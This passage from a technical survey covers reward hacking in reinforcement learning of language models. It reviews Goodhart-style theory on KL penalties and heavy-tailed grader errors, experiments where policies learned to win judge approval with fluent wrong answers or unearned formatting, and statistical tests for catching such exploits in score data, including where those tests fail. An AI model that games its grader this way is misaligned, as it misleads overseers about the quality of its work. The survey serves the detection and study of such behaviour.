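Whether the penalty prevents the change depends on how much higher these responses score than ordinary ones. With a penalty coefficient $\beta$ of 0.1 (the weight on divergence in the training objective, unrelated to Gao and colleagues' $\beta$), the change adds a penalty of 0.008 points of reward. It also raises the average reward by 1% of the difference in score, so it increases the training objective if that difference is more than about 0.8 points.

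The group has no reason to stop at 1% either. As the first section explained, the ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the group's odds by $\exp(\text{lead}/\beta)$. For a group that starts at one in a million and leads by 20 points, this gives:

| Penalty coefficient $\beta$ | Group's share of the ideal policy's output |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.015% |
| 2 | 2.2% |
| 1 | 99.8% |

Halving the penalty coefficient from 2 to 1 increases the high-score group's share of outputs from a small fraction to nearly all. These shares are for the best policy under the penalty, which a real run may never find.

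Looking at KL divergence as well as the average score would not distinguish the two policies in the previous example. Raising the mean of the normal distribution by 1 requires a divergence of at least 0.50 nats, and moving 5% of the output to a group that started at one in a million requires 0.49.

Other measures of distance do distinguish them. *Rényi divergence* of order 2 is the logarithm of the average of $P/Q$, where $P$ and $Q$ are the new and old probabilities of a response and the average is over the new policy's output. Because it averages the ratios before taking the logarithm, a few responses with a huge ratio dominate it. The divergence is 1.0 for shifting every score by 1 and 7.8 for moving 5% of the output.

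### Heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a theorem about this weakness of KL divergence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the proxy score as true quality plus an error and ask how often very large errors occur.

The answer depends on the *tail* of the error distribution. In a light-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks at least as fast as some exponential, such as $e^{-x}$. In a heavy-tailed one, it shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For example, if the chance of exceeding $x$ is $1/x^3$, an error above 100 occurs once in a million responses. If the chance is $e^{-x}$, an error that large occurs less than once in $10^{43}$ responses.

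The proof builds a policy with a high proxy score and almost no divergence. It picks a threshold $t$ and makes scores above $t$ occur with probability $1/t$. Those responses score at least $t$ each, so together they add about 1 point or more to the mean. The rest of the output keeps its old proportions. The remaining step is to see what happens to the KL cost as $t$ grows:

| Threshold $t$ | Share of output moved | Cost with tail $1/x^3$ | Cost with tail $e^{-x}$ | Cost with a normal tail |
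|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 500 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence needed for a given gain in average score approaches zero as $t$ grows. This is true for a gain of 1,000 points as well as for a gain of 1. True quality stays about the same because almost all of the output is unchanged. With an exponential tail, the KL divergence needed for a 1-point gain approaches 1 nat, and with a normal tail it grows without limit.

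Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit if the error and true quality are independent, both are light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit.

It matters a great deal whether the noise is independent of true quality. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, true quality follows a normal distribution, and the proxy is exactly right about very good and very bad responses but noisy about average ones. The noise is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Even so, selecting for ever higher proxy scores eventually picks average responses with large noise, and the expected quality returns to where it began. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall.

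The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy score and the divergence would both keep growing. The theorem also concerns limits, while real responses have a maximum length and therefore a highest possible score.

A separate high-score group doesn't need a heavy tail, only a high enough score and enough responses in it. A yes-or-no judge's scores have no tail because they cannot exceed 1, yet policies have filled their output with responses that such judges wrongly accept. A light tail therefore rules out the unlimited version of the problem, but a policy can still move into a high-score group.

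### What measured tails look like

The scores from the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. The larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 responses from a chat model, and a smaller model did the same for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

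Samples of this size would usually miss a rare group, so Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences. The best one they found scored only 1.9 points above the chat model's average, and its probability under that model was about $e^{-1340}$. A model trained to write it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model, and its mean score would be 0.02 higher. The one-in-a-million response in the earlier example requires about 160 times less KL divergence, purely because it is more probable before training.

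The optimized gibberish described in the third section suggests that some newer reward models allow much larger errors. But a policy may have to change a lot to adopt a high-scoring response that it almost never writes. If the starting policy's probability for that gibberish were $e^{-1000}$, writing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the starting policy. The greater concern is ordinary text that a policy already writes occasionally, such as a stock opening phrase, even if the grader overrates it by much less.

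Later measurements of tails are few and less direct. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, examined a toxicity classifier instead of a reward model and found that its apparently heavy tail vanished once the scores were on an unbounded scale. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, deliberately created a heavy tail by stretching a reward model's scores without changing their order. When they trained with a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then fell, while penalties based on Rényi divergence kept the proxy and gold scores closer together. Their experiment demonstrates the mechanism but does not establish that reward models in use have such tails.

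### Exploitation through fluent wrong answers

Some runs fit neither pattern well. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school maths problems against judges that did not receive a reference answer. The reward was the judge's rescaled logit gap between "yes" and "no", so a response that made the judge slightly more confident earned slightly more reward. The runs had no KL penalty.

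In one of the 12 pairings of policy and judge, a 3-billion-parameter judge graded the smaller policy. Over 150 steps, the share of answers to held-out problems that the judge accepted rose from 0.57 to 0.91, while the share that were correct fell from 0.33 to 0.25. With a weaker judge of about 1 billion parameters, acceptance reached 1.00 and accuracy dropped to 0.02. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose only from 0.47 to 0.58 and accuracy stayed at 0.33.

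The policies did this by writing ordinary but wrong solutions. In one example, a policy correctly found that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31, and the judge accepted it. Wang and an AI assistant read 220 answers that had been counted as wrong but that the judge had accepted. The first error was a wrong plan, such as a missing step, in 127 answers, an arithmetic slip in 54, and a misreading of the problem in 28. Five answers turned out to be correct. They saw no colons, bare openers or other token-level exploits.

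A likely reason for their absence is that the policies were first trained on 2,000 full solutions, so they probably almost never wrote a bare opener. The continuous reward may also have mattered, because small changes in wording and reasoning could raise the score. Wang did not test either explanation.

These runs also lack the early improvement that defines gradual overoptimization. Averaged over seeds, no pairing improved accuracy on held-out problems by more than 0.04 at any point. When Wang rewarded the larger policy for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by 0.054, so that policy could still improve. The smaller policy showed no detectable gain from the same change. Wang therefore describes the runs as exploiting false positives that the judge produced from the start.

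The study mainly tested whether a policy exploits a judge faster when the judge is only slightly more capable than the policy. Wang measured how many steps the judge's false positive rate took to rise halfway from its starting value to 100%. This took about 26 steps with the 3-billion-parameter judge, but about 90 steps with the larger policy and the 7-billion-parameter judge, even though the capability gap was smaller in that pairing. A second planned comparison also went against the idea that a wide gap protects the judge.

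The extent of exploitation depended more clearly on the judge. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to accept fewer wrong answers at the end, with a rank correlation of −0.69. However, twelve pairings that share judges and policies are too few to confirm this, and the study could not formally separate the effect of the judge's own ability from that of the gap.

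Different seeds gave similar timings in some pairings. The four runs behind the 26-step figure reached the halfway point after 21 to 34 steps. Against the 7-billion-parameter judge, one run of the smaller policy reached it at step 119, and the other three never did. The false positive rate in those runs levelled off just below the halfway mark, so small variations were enough to determine which runs crossed it.

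### Can a smooth curve hide many small jumps?

Suppose a policy learns ten shortcuts one after another. Each adds the same amount to the score, and a response can use several at once. The share of responses using each shortcut follows a logistic curve, rising from 10% to 90% in 88 steps, and the midpoints of these curves are 100 steps apart. Between the first midpoint and the last, the total gain departs from a straight line by at most half a percent of its final value, so ten fairly abrupt changes would look like steady progress.

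Gao and colleagues give an example of how averaging hides jumps in the gold score. One of their prompts asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The response with the highest proxy score was "A sponge" among 10 samples (gold score 0.48), an answer about a tornado among 100 samples (−0.34), and one about potholes among 30,000 samples (0.55). The smooth curve appeared only after averaging over many questions. However, these jumps came from unrelated answers to one question, not from a shortcut that works on many prompts.

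Rubric scores seem especially likely to combine many small changes. The medical rubrics that Yang and colleagues used for training had about 30 criteria on average, and a template can satisfy one criterion without affecting the others. They report that the training judge wrongly marked more and more criteria as met. This could reflect either a series of separate discoveries or a slow drift towards emptier answers. Telling the two apart would require tracking each criterion through training to see whether its errors rose suddenly.

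Even a single shortcut can spread gradually. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* estimated when hacking started using 12 combinations of thresholds for the reward gap and for how common the shortcut was. In four of the six hacked runs, all 12 estimates fell within 14 steps of each other. For the output format that was hard for the policy to produce, they were spread over 142 steps.

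Style can also change abruptly while the average stays smooth. In one of Wang's pairings, between 73% and 95% of training responses contained the required answer marker during the first 50 steps, but at most 2% did during the next 50. It is unclear whether dropping the marker earned any reward. The change would have been obvious from a count of responses with the marker, but not from a plot of average accuracy.

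### Comparing the patterns

The boundaries are loose, and one run can move from one pattern to another. The columns describe typical cases.

| | Gradual overoptimization | Fluent wrong answers | Separate high-score group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score shape | Most scores move up together, and the median rises with the mean | The judge accepts a growing share of ordinary-looking answers | A few scores lie far above the rest, or a judge accepts nearly all responses of one kind |
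| Timing | Gold score rises, peaks and falls over hundreds of steps | False positives climb within tens of steps, with little or no early gain in accuracy | A long quiet period, then a takeover within one or two hundred steps |
| Variation between seeds | Little evidence, because nearly all settings in the rubric study had one run | Modest in some pairings, such as 21 to 34 steps | Large, with some seeds collapsing and others not under the same settings |
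| KL divergence | Grows steadily during training | Already 5 to 7 nats early in the exploitation in one pairing | Very small while the group is rare, then rises sharply |
| Visible content | Text that is on topic but increasingly long, formulaic or empty | Complete solutions with a wrong step | One narrow pattern on many prompts, such as a bare opener or an empty answer |

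## Statistical tests on the scores

The grader's scores are usually the only data available for every response in a run. Several standard statistical methods can be used to look for a separate high-scoring group in them. The methods differ in how large the group must be to be detected, what else can produce a positive result, and whether they still work once most responses belong to the group. None of them shows whether the responses in the group deserve their high scores.

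### Putting the scores on one scale

As explained in the third section, pooling scores from different prompts can create two peaks even when no response is unusual for its prompt. Differences in prompt difficulty can also create two peaks, with answers to easy problems in the upper one and answers to hard problems in the lower. If the next batch contains more easy problems, the upper peak grows, as it would if an exploit were spreading.

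Differences between prompts can be large enough to produce separate peaks. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on several reward models and scored 50 images for each of three prompts. One of the reward models, CLIP, measures how well an image matches its prompt. Its mean scores for the three prompts were 0.22, 0.14 and 0.30, with standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.04, so a histogram combining the scores for the second and third prompts would have two clear peaks.

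The remedy is to compare each response with reference scores for the same prompt:

$$z = \frac{r - m_x}{s_x}$$

Here $r$ is the response's score, and $m_x$ and $s_x$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reference scores for prompt $x$. A $z$ of 3 means the response scored three standard deviations above the starting policy's mean on that prompt. Standardizing also removes the arbitrary scale of the raw scores. *RewardBench* notes, for example, that reward models trained with DPO, a method based on the probabilities of whole responses, give only large negative scores.

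The mean and standard deviation must come from the starting policy. If they came from the current responses, as in the group-normalized advantage, the average $z$ would be zero at every step, even when most responses used an exploit.

Small reference sets produce too many high $z$ values. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, 0.1% of new responses would have a $z$ above 3.09 if $m_x$ and $s_x$ were known exactly. Because they are estimated from the reference responses, the share is 1.1% with 8 references per prompt and 0.16% with 64. A simple correction is to standardize each reference response against the other references for its prompt and take the cutoff from those values instead of from the normal distribution. Prompts whose reference scores are all equal have an $s_x$ of zero and need separate treatment.

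Standardization removes peaks caused by differences between prompts, but not peaks within a single prompt. The two peaks that Faria and Smith found before any reinforcement learning were within a single prompt, so the reference scores need a separate histogram.

### Counting scores above a reference cutoff

The simplest test counts the responses that score above the 99.9th percentile of the reference scores. Its null hypothesis is that the new scores come from the same distribution as the reference scores. Of 256 responses, 0.26 should then exceed the cutoff on average, and the chance of five or more is

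$$P(X \ge 5) = \sum_{j=5}^{256} \binom{256}{j}\, 0.001^{\,j}\; 0.999^{\,256-j} \approx 0.000007$$

or about 7 in a million. If a group lies entirely above the cutoff and the other responses are unchanged, the chance of detecting it in a single batch depends on its share:

| Group's share of responses | Expected scores above the cutoff | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 0.0007% |
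| 1% | 2.8 | 15% |
| 2% | 5.4 | 62% |
| 4% | 10.5 | 98% |

The cutoff itself is an estimate. With 1,000 reference scores, a natural choice is the highest of them. If nothing has changed, all 1,256 scores are equally likely to appear in any order, so the chance that the top five are all new is

$$\frac{256}{1256}\cdot\frac{255}{1255}\cdot\frac{254}{1254}\cdot\frac{253}{1253}\cdot\frac{252}{1252} \approx 0.00034$$

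This is almost 50 times the nominal rate. With 10,000 reference scores and the tenth-highest as the cutoff, the chance is about 15 in a million.

These calculations also assume that responses are independent. Eight responses to one prompt often share an opening or an approach, so if something about that prompt changes, all eight may cross the cutoff together. Counting prompts with at least one high score, instead of counting individual responses, makes the test less sensitive to this dependence.

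The count of scores above the cutoff does not distinguish a separate group from general improvement. If every response improves by one standard deviation, the expected count rises to 4.7, and the test raises an alarm about half the time. The median helps tell the two apart because a small group barely changes it.

### The dip test

The dip test asks whether the scores have more than one peak. Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, defined its statistic as the distance between the data and the closest one-peaked distribution:

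$$D = \min_{G}\; \max_x \,|F(x) - G(x)|$$

$F(x)$ is the share of scores at or below $x$, and $G$ ranges over all distributions with a single peak. The null hypothesis is that the scores come from a single-peaked distribution. Many distributions satisfy it, so the test uses the uniform distribution, which is flat and therefore barely counts as single-peaked. The p-value is the chance that a uniform sample of the same size has at least as large a dip, as Mächler explains in *Dip Test Distributions, P-values, and other Explorations*. His example uses 272 waiting times between eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser. These times have two well-known peaks, and the test gives a p-value of about 0.002.

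The dip test is not sensitive to skew. In an example from the R Project (2024), a sample of 301 cubed exponential random numbers has one peak and a very long upper tail, and the test gives a dip of 0.0073 and a p-value of 1.

However, a small group cannot produce a large dip, however far away it is. If it contains a share $w$ of the responses, the dip is at most $w/2$. To see why, let $F_0$ be the one-peaked distribution of ordinary scores and $H$ that of the group, so that

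$$F = (1-w)F_0 + wH$$

Now construct a one-peaked distribution close to $F$. Shrink the ordinary distribution to a share of $1 - w/2$, and spread the remaining $w/2$ evenly from its peak to a point extremely far to the right. Call this thin layer $U$:

$$G = \left(1-\tfrac{w}{2}\right)F_0 + \tfrac{w}{2}\,U$$

Adding a flat layer that begins at the peak does not create another peak. Subtracting gives

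$$F - G = \tfrac{w}{2}\,(2H - F_0 - U)$$

The group scores higher than ordinary responses, so at any score $x$, $H$ lies between 0 and $F_0$, and $2H - F_0$ lies between −1 and 1. Stretching the layer further makes $U$ as small as desired over the range of actual scores. The distance between $F$ and $G$ is then at most $w/2$. The dip is the smallest such distance, so it is also at most $w/2$. For a tight, distant group, the dip is almost exactly $w/2$, because $F$ rises by $w$ over a short stretch where any suitable $G$ is nearly flat.

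The smallest detectable group follows from the critical values. MIT's *Dip Handout II* (2015) fits a formula to simulated values for samples of 500 to 5,000:

$$D_{5\%} \approx \frac{0.5459}{\sqrt{n}} - \frac{0.3381}{n}$$

| Number of scores | Dip needed for p < 0.05 | Smallest detectable share | Responses in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.0328 | 6.6% | 17 |
| 1,000 | 0.0169 | 3.4% | 34 |
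| 5,000 | 0.0077 | 1.5% | 77 |

The first row is a slight extrapolation of the formula. Random unevenness in the ordinary scores can also allow a somewhat smaller group to reach the threshold. Even so, the dip test needs about 17 high scores out of 256, compared with five for the count.

Part of this weakness comes from the uniform null. In *Z-Dip*, Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025) applied the dip test to simulated normal samples. With more than 50 values per sample, the false alarm rate was 0.000, although the nominal rate was 5%. An alternative is Silverman's test, which measures how much the histogram must be smoothed to leave one peak. *Macros to Conduct Tests of Multimodality in SAS* (2018) reports that it has more power in moderate and large samples.

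Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because the test then rejects the null hypothesis for trivial bumps. Di Martino and colleagues suggest computing the dip on many random subsets of 100 values, subtracting the mean dip of uniform samples of that size, dividing by the standard deviation of those dips, and averaging the results. An average above 1.85 indicates more than one peak. This is sensible for ordinary data, but with 100 values the smallest group the test can detect is about 10% of the scores, and averaging over more subsets does not lower that limit. The method could therefore miss an exploit in its early stages.

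### One normal distribution or two

Another approach fits the scores twice, first with one normal distribution and then with a mixture of two, and compares the fits with the Bayesian information criterion:

$$\mathrm{BIC} = k \ln n - 2 \ln L$$

where $L$ is the likelihood of the scores under the fitted model, $n$ is their number and $k$ counts the fitted parameters. Lower is better. One normal has two parameters (a mean and a standard deviation) and the mixture has five (two of each, plus the group's share). With 256 scores, the mixture wins if it raises the log-likelihood by more than $\tfrac{3}{2}\ln 256$, or 8.3.

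A distant group passes this test easily. If 5% of the responses lie 8 standard deviations above the rest, the mixture raises the log-likelihood by about 128. Even two such responses out of 256 raise it by about 40. The method is too sensitive to stray values, because a component can shrink around a single score and make the likelihood grow without limit. In practice, each component needs a minimum width and a minimum number of responses.

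The null hypothesis here is that the scores follow one normal distribution, which is much narrower than the null hypothesis of the dip test. Data with one skewed peak violate it. *Handicap principle implies emergence of dimorphic mating displays* (2015), a paper on animal ornaments, warns that a mixture will generally fit such data better than one normal distribution, even though there is only one group. For 256 scores from an exponential distribution, which has a single peak at zero, a suitable mixture improves the log-likelihood by more than 50 on average.

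The mixture also fits better if the reference scores for a prompt already have two peaks. In that case, it is more useful to test whether the trained policy's scores need a third component. If the original two are enough and the higher-scoring one has grown, the policy may be producing more of the responses that the grader already scored highly.

### The bimodality coefficient

The bimodality coefficient needs no fitting:

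$$b = \frac{\text{skewness}^2 + 1}{\text{kurtosis}}$$

The bimodality coefficient is (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis. Skewness measures how lopsided the scores are, and kurtosis measures how much of their spread comes from extreme values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3 and a coefficient of 0.33. A uniform distribution has a coefficient of 5/9, or about 0.556, and by the usual rule a higher value suggests two peaks.

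With 5% of responses 8 standard deviations above the others, the skewness is 2.70 and the kurtosis 11.5, so $b$ is 0.72, well above the cutoff. But strong skew alone can also put $b$ above the cutoff, and this is likely to happen with scores that have a floor and a long upper tail. For example, a gamma distribution with shape 0.5 has a skewness of 2.83, a kurtosis of 15 and a $b$ of 0.60. MIT's *Unimodality and the Dip Statistic* (2015) shows that gamma distributions with a shape below 1 have only one peak, at zero.

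The coefficient also misses small groups. If only 0.7% of responses score 8 standard deviations above the rest, the coefficient is 0.32, slightly lower than for a normal distribution. It is useful as a quick dashboard number, but the dip test is a better guide to whether the scores have two peaks.

### Estimating the tail

Tail estimates measure how quickly high scores become rare. The Hill estimator uses the $k$ highest scores and the next one below them:

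$$\hat\xi = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{X_{(i)}}{X_{(k+1)}}$$

where $X_{(1)}$ is the highest score. If the chance of exceeding $x$ falls as $1/x^3$, the estimate approaches 1/3. For light tails it drifts towards zero as the sample grows and the estimate uses only more extreme scores. The usual practice is to plot it for many values of $k$ and look for a stable stretch.

This estimator suits quantities with a natural zero, such as incomes, but a reward model's scores have none. Suppose the five highest scores are 10, 8, 6, 5 and 4. With $k = 4$ the estimate is 0.56, which indicates a very heavy tail. If every score were 100 points higher, the estimate would be 0.03.

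Kwa and colleagues used the Hill estimator and plots comparing the scores with normal and exponential distributions. For responses from a chat model, the Hill estimate never stabilized, so it gave no evidence of a heavy tail. For random tokens, it was about 0.20 at the highest scores but fluctuated at lower scores. The plots are useful because their shape, unlike the Hill estimate, does not depend on the scores' zero point.

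The generalized Pareto distribution also avoids the problem. It describes only how far scores exceed a threshold $u$:

$$P(X - u > y \mid X > u) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale. A positive $\xi$ means a heavy tail, zero means an exponential one, and a negative value means that scores have an upper limit. One simple estimate uses the mean $m$ and variance $v$ of the excesses:

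$$\hat\xi = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{m^2}{v}\right)$$

A separate group confuses it, because a bump is not a tail. The table shows the estimate for standard normal scores plus a group 8 standard deviations up, with a threshold of 2:

| Group's share | Estimated $\xi$ | Apparent tail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.11 | Light |
| 0.5% | 0.31 | Heavy |
| 5% | −0.75 | Strictly limited |

As the exploit becomes ten times as common, the tail estimate changes from a value that signals a problem to one that looks safe. By then most scores above the threshold belong to the high-score group, and they cluster around 8 instead of becoming steadily rarer at higher values. Tail estimates are therefore more useful for examining a grader before training than for monitoring a run. They also need a lot of data, because only about six of 256 ordinary scores exceed 2.

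### After the group has taken over

The next table shows an exploit whose share of responses grows along the logistic curve from the section on training, starting at 0.1%. In this example, the exploit scores 8 standard deviations above ordinary responses, and each batch has 256 responses.

| Step | Group's share | Expected scores above the reference cutoff | Largest possible dip | Bimodality coefficient |
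|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7% | 2 | 0.004 | 0.32 |
| 200 | 5% | 13 | 0.026 | 0.72 |
| 300 | 29% | 74 | 0.144 | 0.84 |
| 400 | 75% | 192 | 0.126 | 0.84 |
| 500 | 96% | 245 | 0.022 | 0.69 |
| 600 | 99.4% | 254 | 0.003 | 0.29 |

The dip must exceed 0.033 to be significant, which it does at steps 300 and 400 but not at steps 200 and 500. The dip is at most half the smaller group's share of the responses, and once most responses use the exploit, the smaller group is the honest one. The bimodality coefficient also falls below its cutoff by step 600. By then only one or two responses in a batch are honest, so there is almost no second group for a two-component fit to find.

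The count keeps rising because its cutoff comes from the starting policy. It crosses the threshold of five at around step 150, more than 60 steps before the dip test becomes significant, and by step 600 almost every response exceeds the cutoff. Regularly replacing the reference responses with newer ones from the policy in training would remove this advantage.

### Tests across training steps

Change-point tests look for a moment at which a series shifted. A common one uses cumulative sums. Let $Y_t$ be some statistic of the scores at step $t$, $S_k$ the sum of its first $k$ values, $T$ the number of steps and $\hat\sigma$ the standard deviation of the step-to-step noise:

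$$C = \max_k \frac{\left|S_k - \frac{k}{T} S_T\right|}{\hat\sigma \sqrt{T}}$$

The null hypothesis is a constant mean with independent noise, and the 5% critical value for long series is 1.36. Over 1,000 steps, the test can detect a shift as small as 0.17 standard deviations if it happens halfway through. A shift 50 steps before the end must be about 0.9 standard deviations to be detected. The test is therefore weakest for recent changes, which matter most during a run.

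The number of scores above the reference cutoff, or the gap between the 99th percentile and the median, is a better series to test than the average score, which changes in any successful run. Neither is foolproof, because either can also jump when a policy suddenly learns a real strategy.

Values at successive steps are also positively correlated, because the policy changes little between them. If the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring steps and falls geometrically as steps get further apart, a test that assumes independence gives a false alarm in 57% of unchanged series instead of 5%.

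Running any test at every step creates a further problem. At a 5% threshold, 1,000 steps with no exploit produce about 50 false alarms. Some conventions are looser still. *Quantifying Polarization* (2025) quotes one that treats dip-test p-values between 0.05 and 0.10 as marginal evidence of two peaks, which could double the number. For the count of high scores among 256 responses, the threshold matters a great deal:

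| Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm per step | Expected in 1,000 steps | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 2.8% | 28 | Nearly 100% |
| 3 or more | 0.23% | 2.3 | 90% |
| 4 or more | 0.014% | 0.14 | 13% |
| 5 or more | 0.0007% | 0.007 | 0.7% |

The table assumes an accurate cutoff. If the cutoff is too low, false alarms recur throughout the run. Another option is to require three or more high scores at each of two consecutive steps. If the batches are independent, this test's false alarm rate is about 5 in a million for each pair of steps, and it detects small, persistent groups more easily than requiring five high scores at a single step.

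### Yes/no verdicts and grades

The tests for two peaks are uninformative when the judge gives yes/no verdicts. The bimodality coefficient of any mixture of zeros and ones is exactly 1. The dip is half the share of the rarer verdict, so a judge that accepts 30% of responses produces a dip of 0.15, far above the critical value, even before training starts.

Grades from 1 to 5 have a similar problem. *Unimodality and the Dip Statistic* proves that the dip is at least half the share of the second most common value. If half of the responses get a 4 and 30% get a 3, the dip is at least 0.15, even if the grades have only one peak. Adding a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5 to each grade fixes this, because it spreads the grades out without creating new peaks.

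For verdicts, comparing the acceptance rate with the starting policy's still works. In the first section's example, the rate rose from 31% to 54%. With 256 responses, that is an increase of about eight standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation for it. The increase could still reflect real progress.

Breaking the acceptance rate down by prompt difficulty may help reveal an exploit. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of the starting policy's responses to hard prompts, 50% for medium ones and 90% for easy ones, but accepts an exploit 85% of the time at every difficulty. When the exploit makes up half of the output, the three rates are 47.5%, 67.5% and 87.5%. The rate has risen by 37.5 points on hard prompts and fallen by 2.5 points on easy ones, which would be odd for a policy that was really learning. However, detecting the drop at three standard errors takes about 1,300 responses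 to easy prompts, and the pattern disappears if the judge also accepts the exploit less often on hard prompts. Nobody seems to have tried this on a real run.

The judge's logit gap between "yes" and "no" is the most promising option where it is available, because all the tests for reward model scores apply to it. It is less informative for judges that reason before giving a verdict.

### Evidence from real training runs

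No published study seems to have applied the dip test to scores from training against a learned grader. The closest use is in *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a platform for training several agents that partly cooperate and partly compete. It applies the test to the final results of runs with different random seeds, and under its rules, authors can claim that the runs had two kinds of outcome only if p is below 0.05. Faria and Smith fit mixtures to reward scores, but the responses came from a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The detection limits for these tests therefore come from calculations with idealized scores, and it is unknown how often the tests would detect a real exploit.

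Ba and colleagues tested simpler statistics on a real training run, with mostly negative results. They trained an image generator on four reward models at once. Human experts judged that reward hacking began at step 200 and traced it to HPS, a model of human preferences. Training on HPS tends to produce garish colours and vertical stripes. The researchers then generated 50 images for one prompt at each of five checkpoints and computed the mean and standard deviation of each reward, as well as a KL divergence from a reference distribution.

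Neither the mean nor the standard deviation of the scores was useful as a warning. The average HPS score fell from 0.256 at step 100 to 0.253 at step 200 and kept falling, although HPS was the reward model that the experts blamed. The standard deviation of the CLIP scores barely changed, from 0.043 at step 100 to 0.042 at step 200.

KL divergence jumped at step 200 for all four rewards, so it could not identify the faulty one. For example, it rose from 9.2 to 20.0 for HPS and from 5.5 to 19.4 for CLIP. By step 300 all four values had dropped to between 5 and 6.2, although the hacking had not stopped, so a check at that step alone would have shown nothing unusual.

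The evidence comes from one prompt and one run, and Ba and colleagues report no tests of peaks or of the upper tail. Such tests might not have done better, because by the dip bound, 50 images are too few to reveal a group smaller than about 14%. The average HPS score was also falling, so counting unusually high HPS scores would probably have found little. Stripes and garish colours may also have spread gradually through all the images without forming a separate group.

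Scores from several graders carry more information than scores from one. Ba and colleagues propose counting the images that score higher than the starting model's on every reward. When they trained on HPS alone, 88.3% of images improved on HPS, but only 8.0% improved on all four rewards. That is barely above the 6.3% expected by chance if each reward were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others.

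## Checking whether high scores are earned

A score test can show that a policy's responses have split into two groups, but either an exploit or a real breakthrough can cause the split. Telling them apart takes information the scores do not contain, such as reference answers, a second grading under different instructions, a model's internal states, or the text of the responses, where a simple search is sometimes enough.

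### A jump from 5% to 95%

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes 16 training runs that combined four language models with four mixtures of rewards. In one run, Qwen3-4B's only reward came from GPT-4o, which compared the model's answers to questions from the HotpotQA dataset with reference answers. Little changed for about 400 steps. Then, within a few hundred steps, the share of HotpotQA answers that GPT-4o accepted rose from about 30% to 95%. The share it accepted also rose from about 5% to 95% on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that the model never trained on. None of the other 15 runs behaved this way.

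Improvement on held-out questions, the usual evidence of real learning, was poor evidence here because GPT-4o graded those answers too. Testing new questions with the same judge only shows whether a trick also works on those questions, as this trick did.

Su then searched each response for the reference answer or its significant words. In a sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 47 responses (31.3%), and 40 of those lacked the reference answer. Only 6.7% of all the responses contained it. GPT-4o had accepted 8 responses from the untrained model, and 1 of those lacked the answer. On 150 HotpotQA questions, 56 of the 76 accepted responses lacked the answer.

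A text search also makes errors, because it misses correct paraphrases and passes wrong answers that happen to contain the right words. The reference answer appeared in 8.0% of the untrained model's SimpleQA responses, while GPT-4o accepted 5.3%. But errors of a few points cannot explain a 25-point gap in a single run.

The acceptance rate on SimpleQA is about 95% in the training curve but 31.3% in the end-of-training sample, and Su does not explain the difference. The standard error for 150 questions is less than 4 percentage points, so the difference is not due to chance. The sample may come from a different checkpoint or use different generation settings. Most of the acceptances in the sample were clearly unearned, but the size of the effect at its peak is uncertain.

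### Judging again and rewriting the response

Su also ran the same judge five times on the same SimpleQA responses. It accepted 32% to 34% of them each time, and 95% to 97% of responses got the same grade in all five runs. This rules out random variation in the judge's grading as the explanation for the scores, but, like the majority votes in the second section, it does not address a consistent bias.

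On HotpotQA, 59% of responses had section headers, compared with at most 22% in any other run. To test whether layout influenced the judge, Su asked GPT-4o to add headers and bullet points to several policies' responses without changing the answers, then had the judge grade them again. A second version of the test used GPT-5 to rewrite the responses. The table shows acceptance rates in percent.

| Policy | Questions | Original | Rewritten by GPT-4o | Rewritten by GPT-5 |
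|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | SimpleQA | 5.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| Mixed rewards | SimpleQA | 4.7 | 16.7 | 22.0 |
| HotpotQA reward only | SimpleQA | 31.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| Untrained | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| Mixed rewards | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 36.7 | 39.3 |
| HotpotQA reward only | HotpotQA | 50.7 | 46.7 | 45.3 |

The first two policies gained 7 to 17 points from every rewrite. The suspect policy lost a little in three of its four comparisons. Su explains the losses by saying that the policy's style already suited this judge so well that any change lowered its score. The exception is GPT-4o's rewrite of the SimpleQA responses, which raised the suspect policy's score by 10 points, almost as much as the other policies gained.

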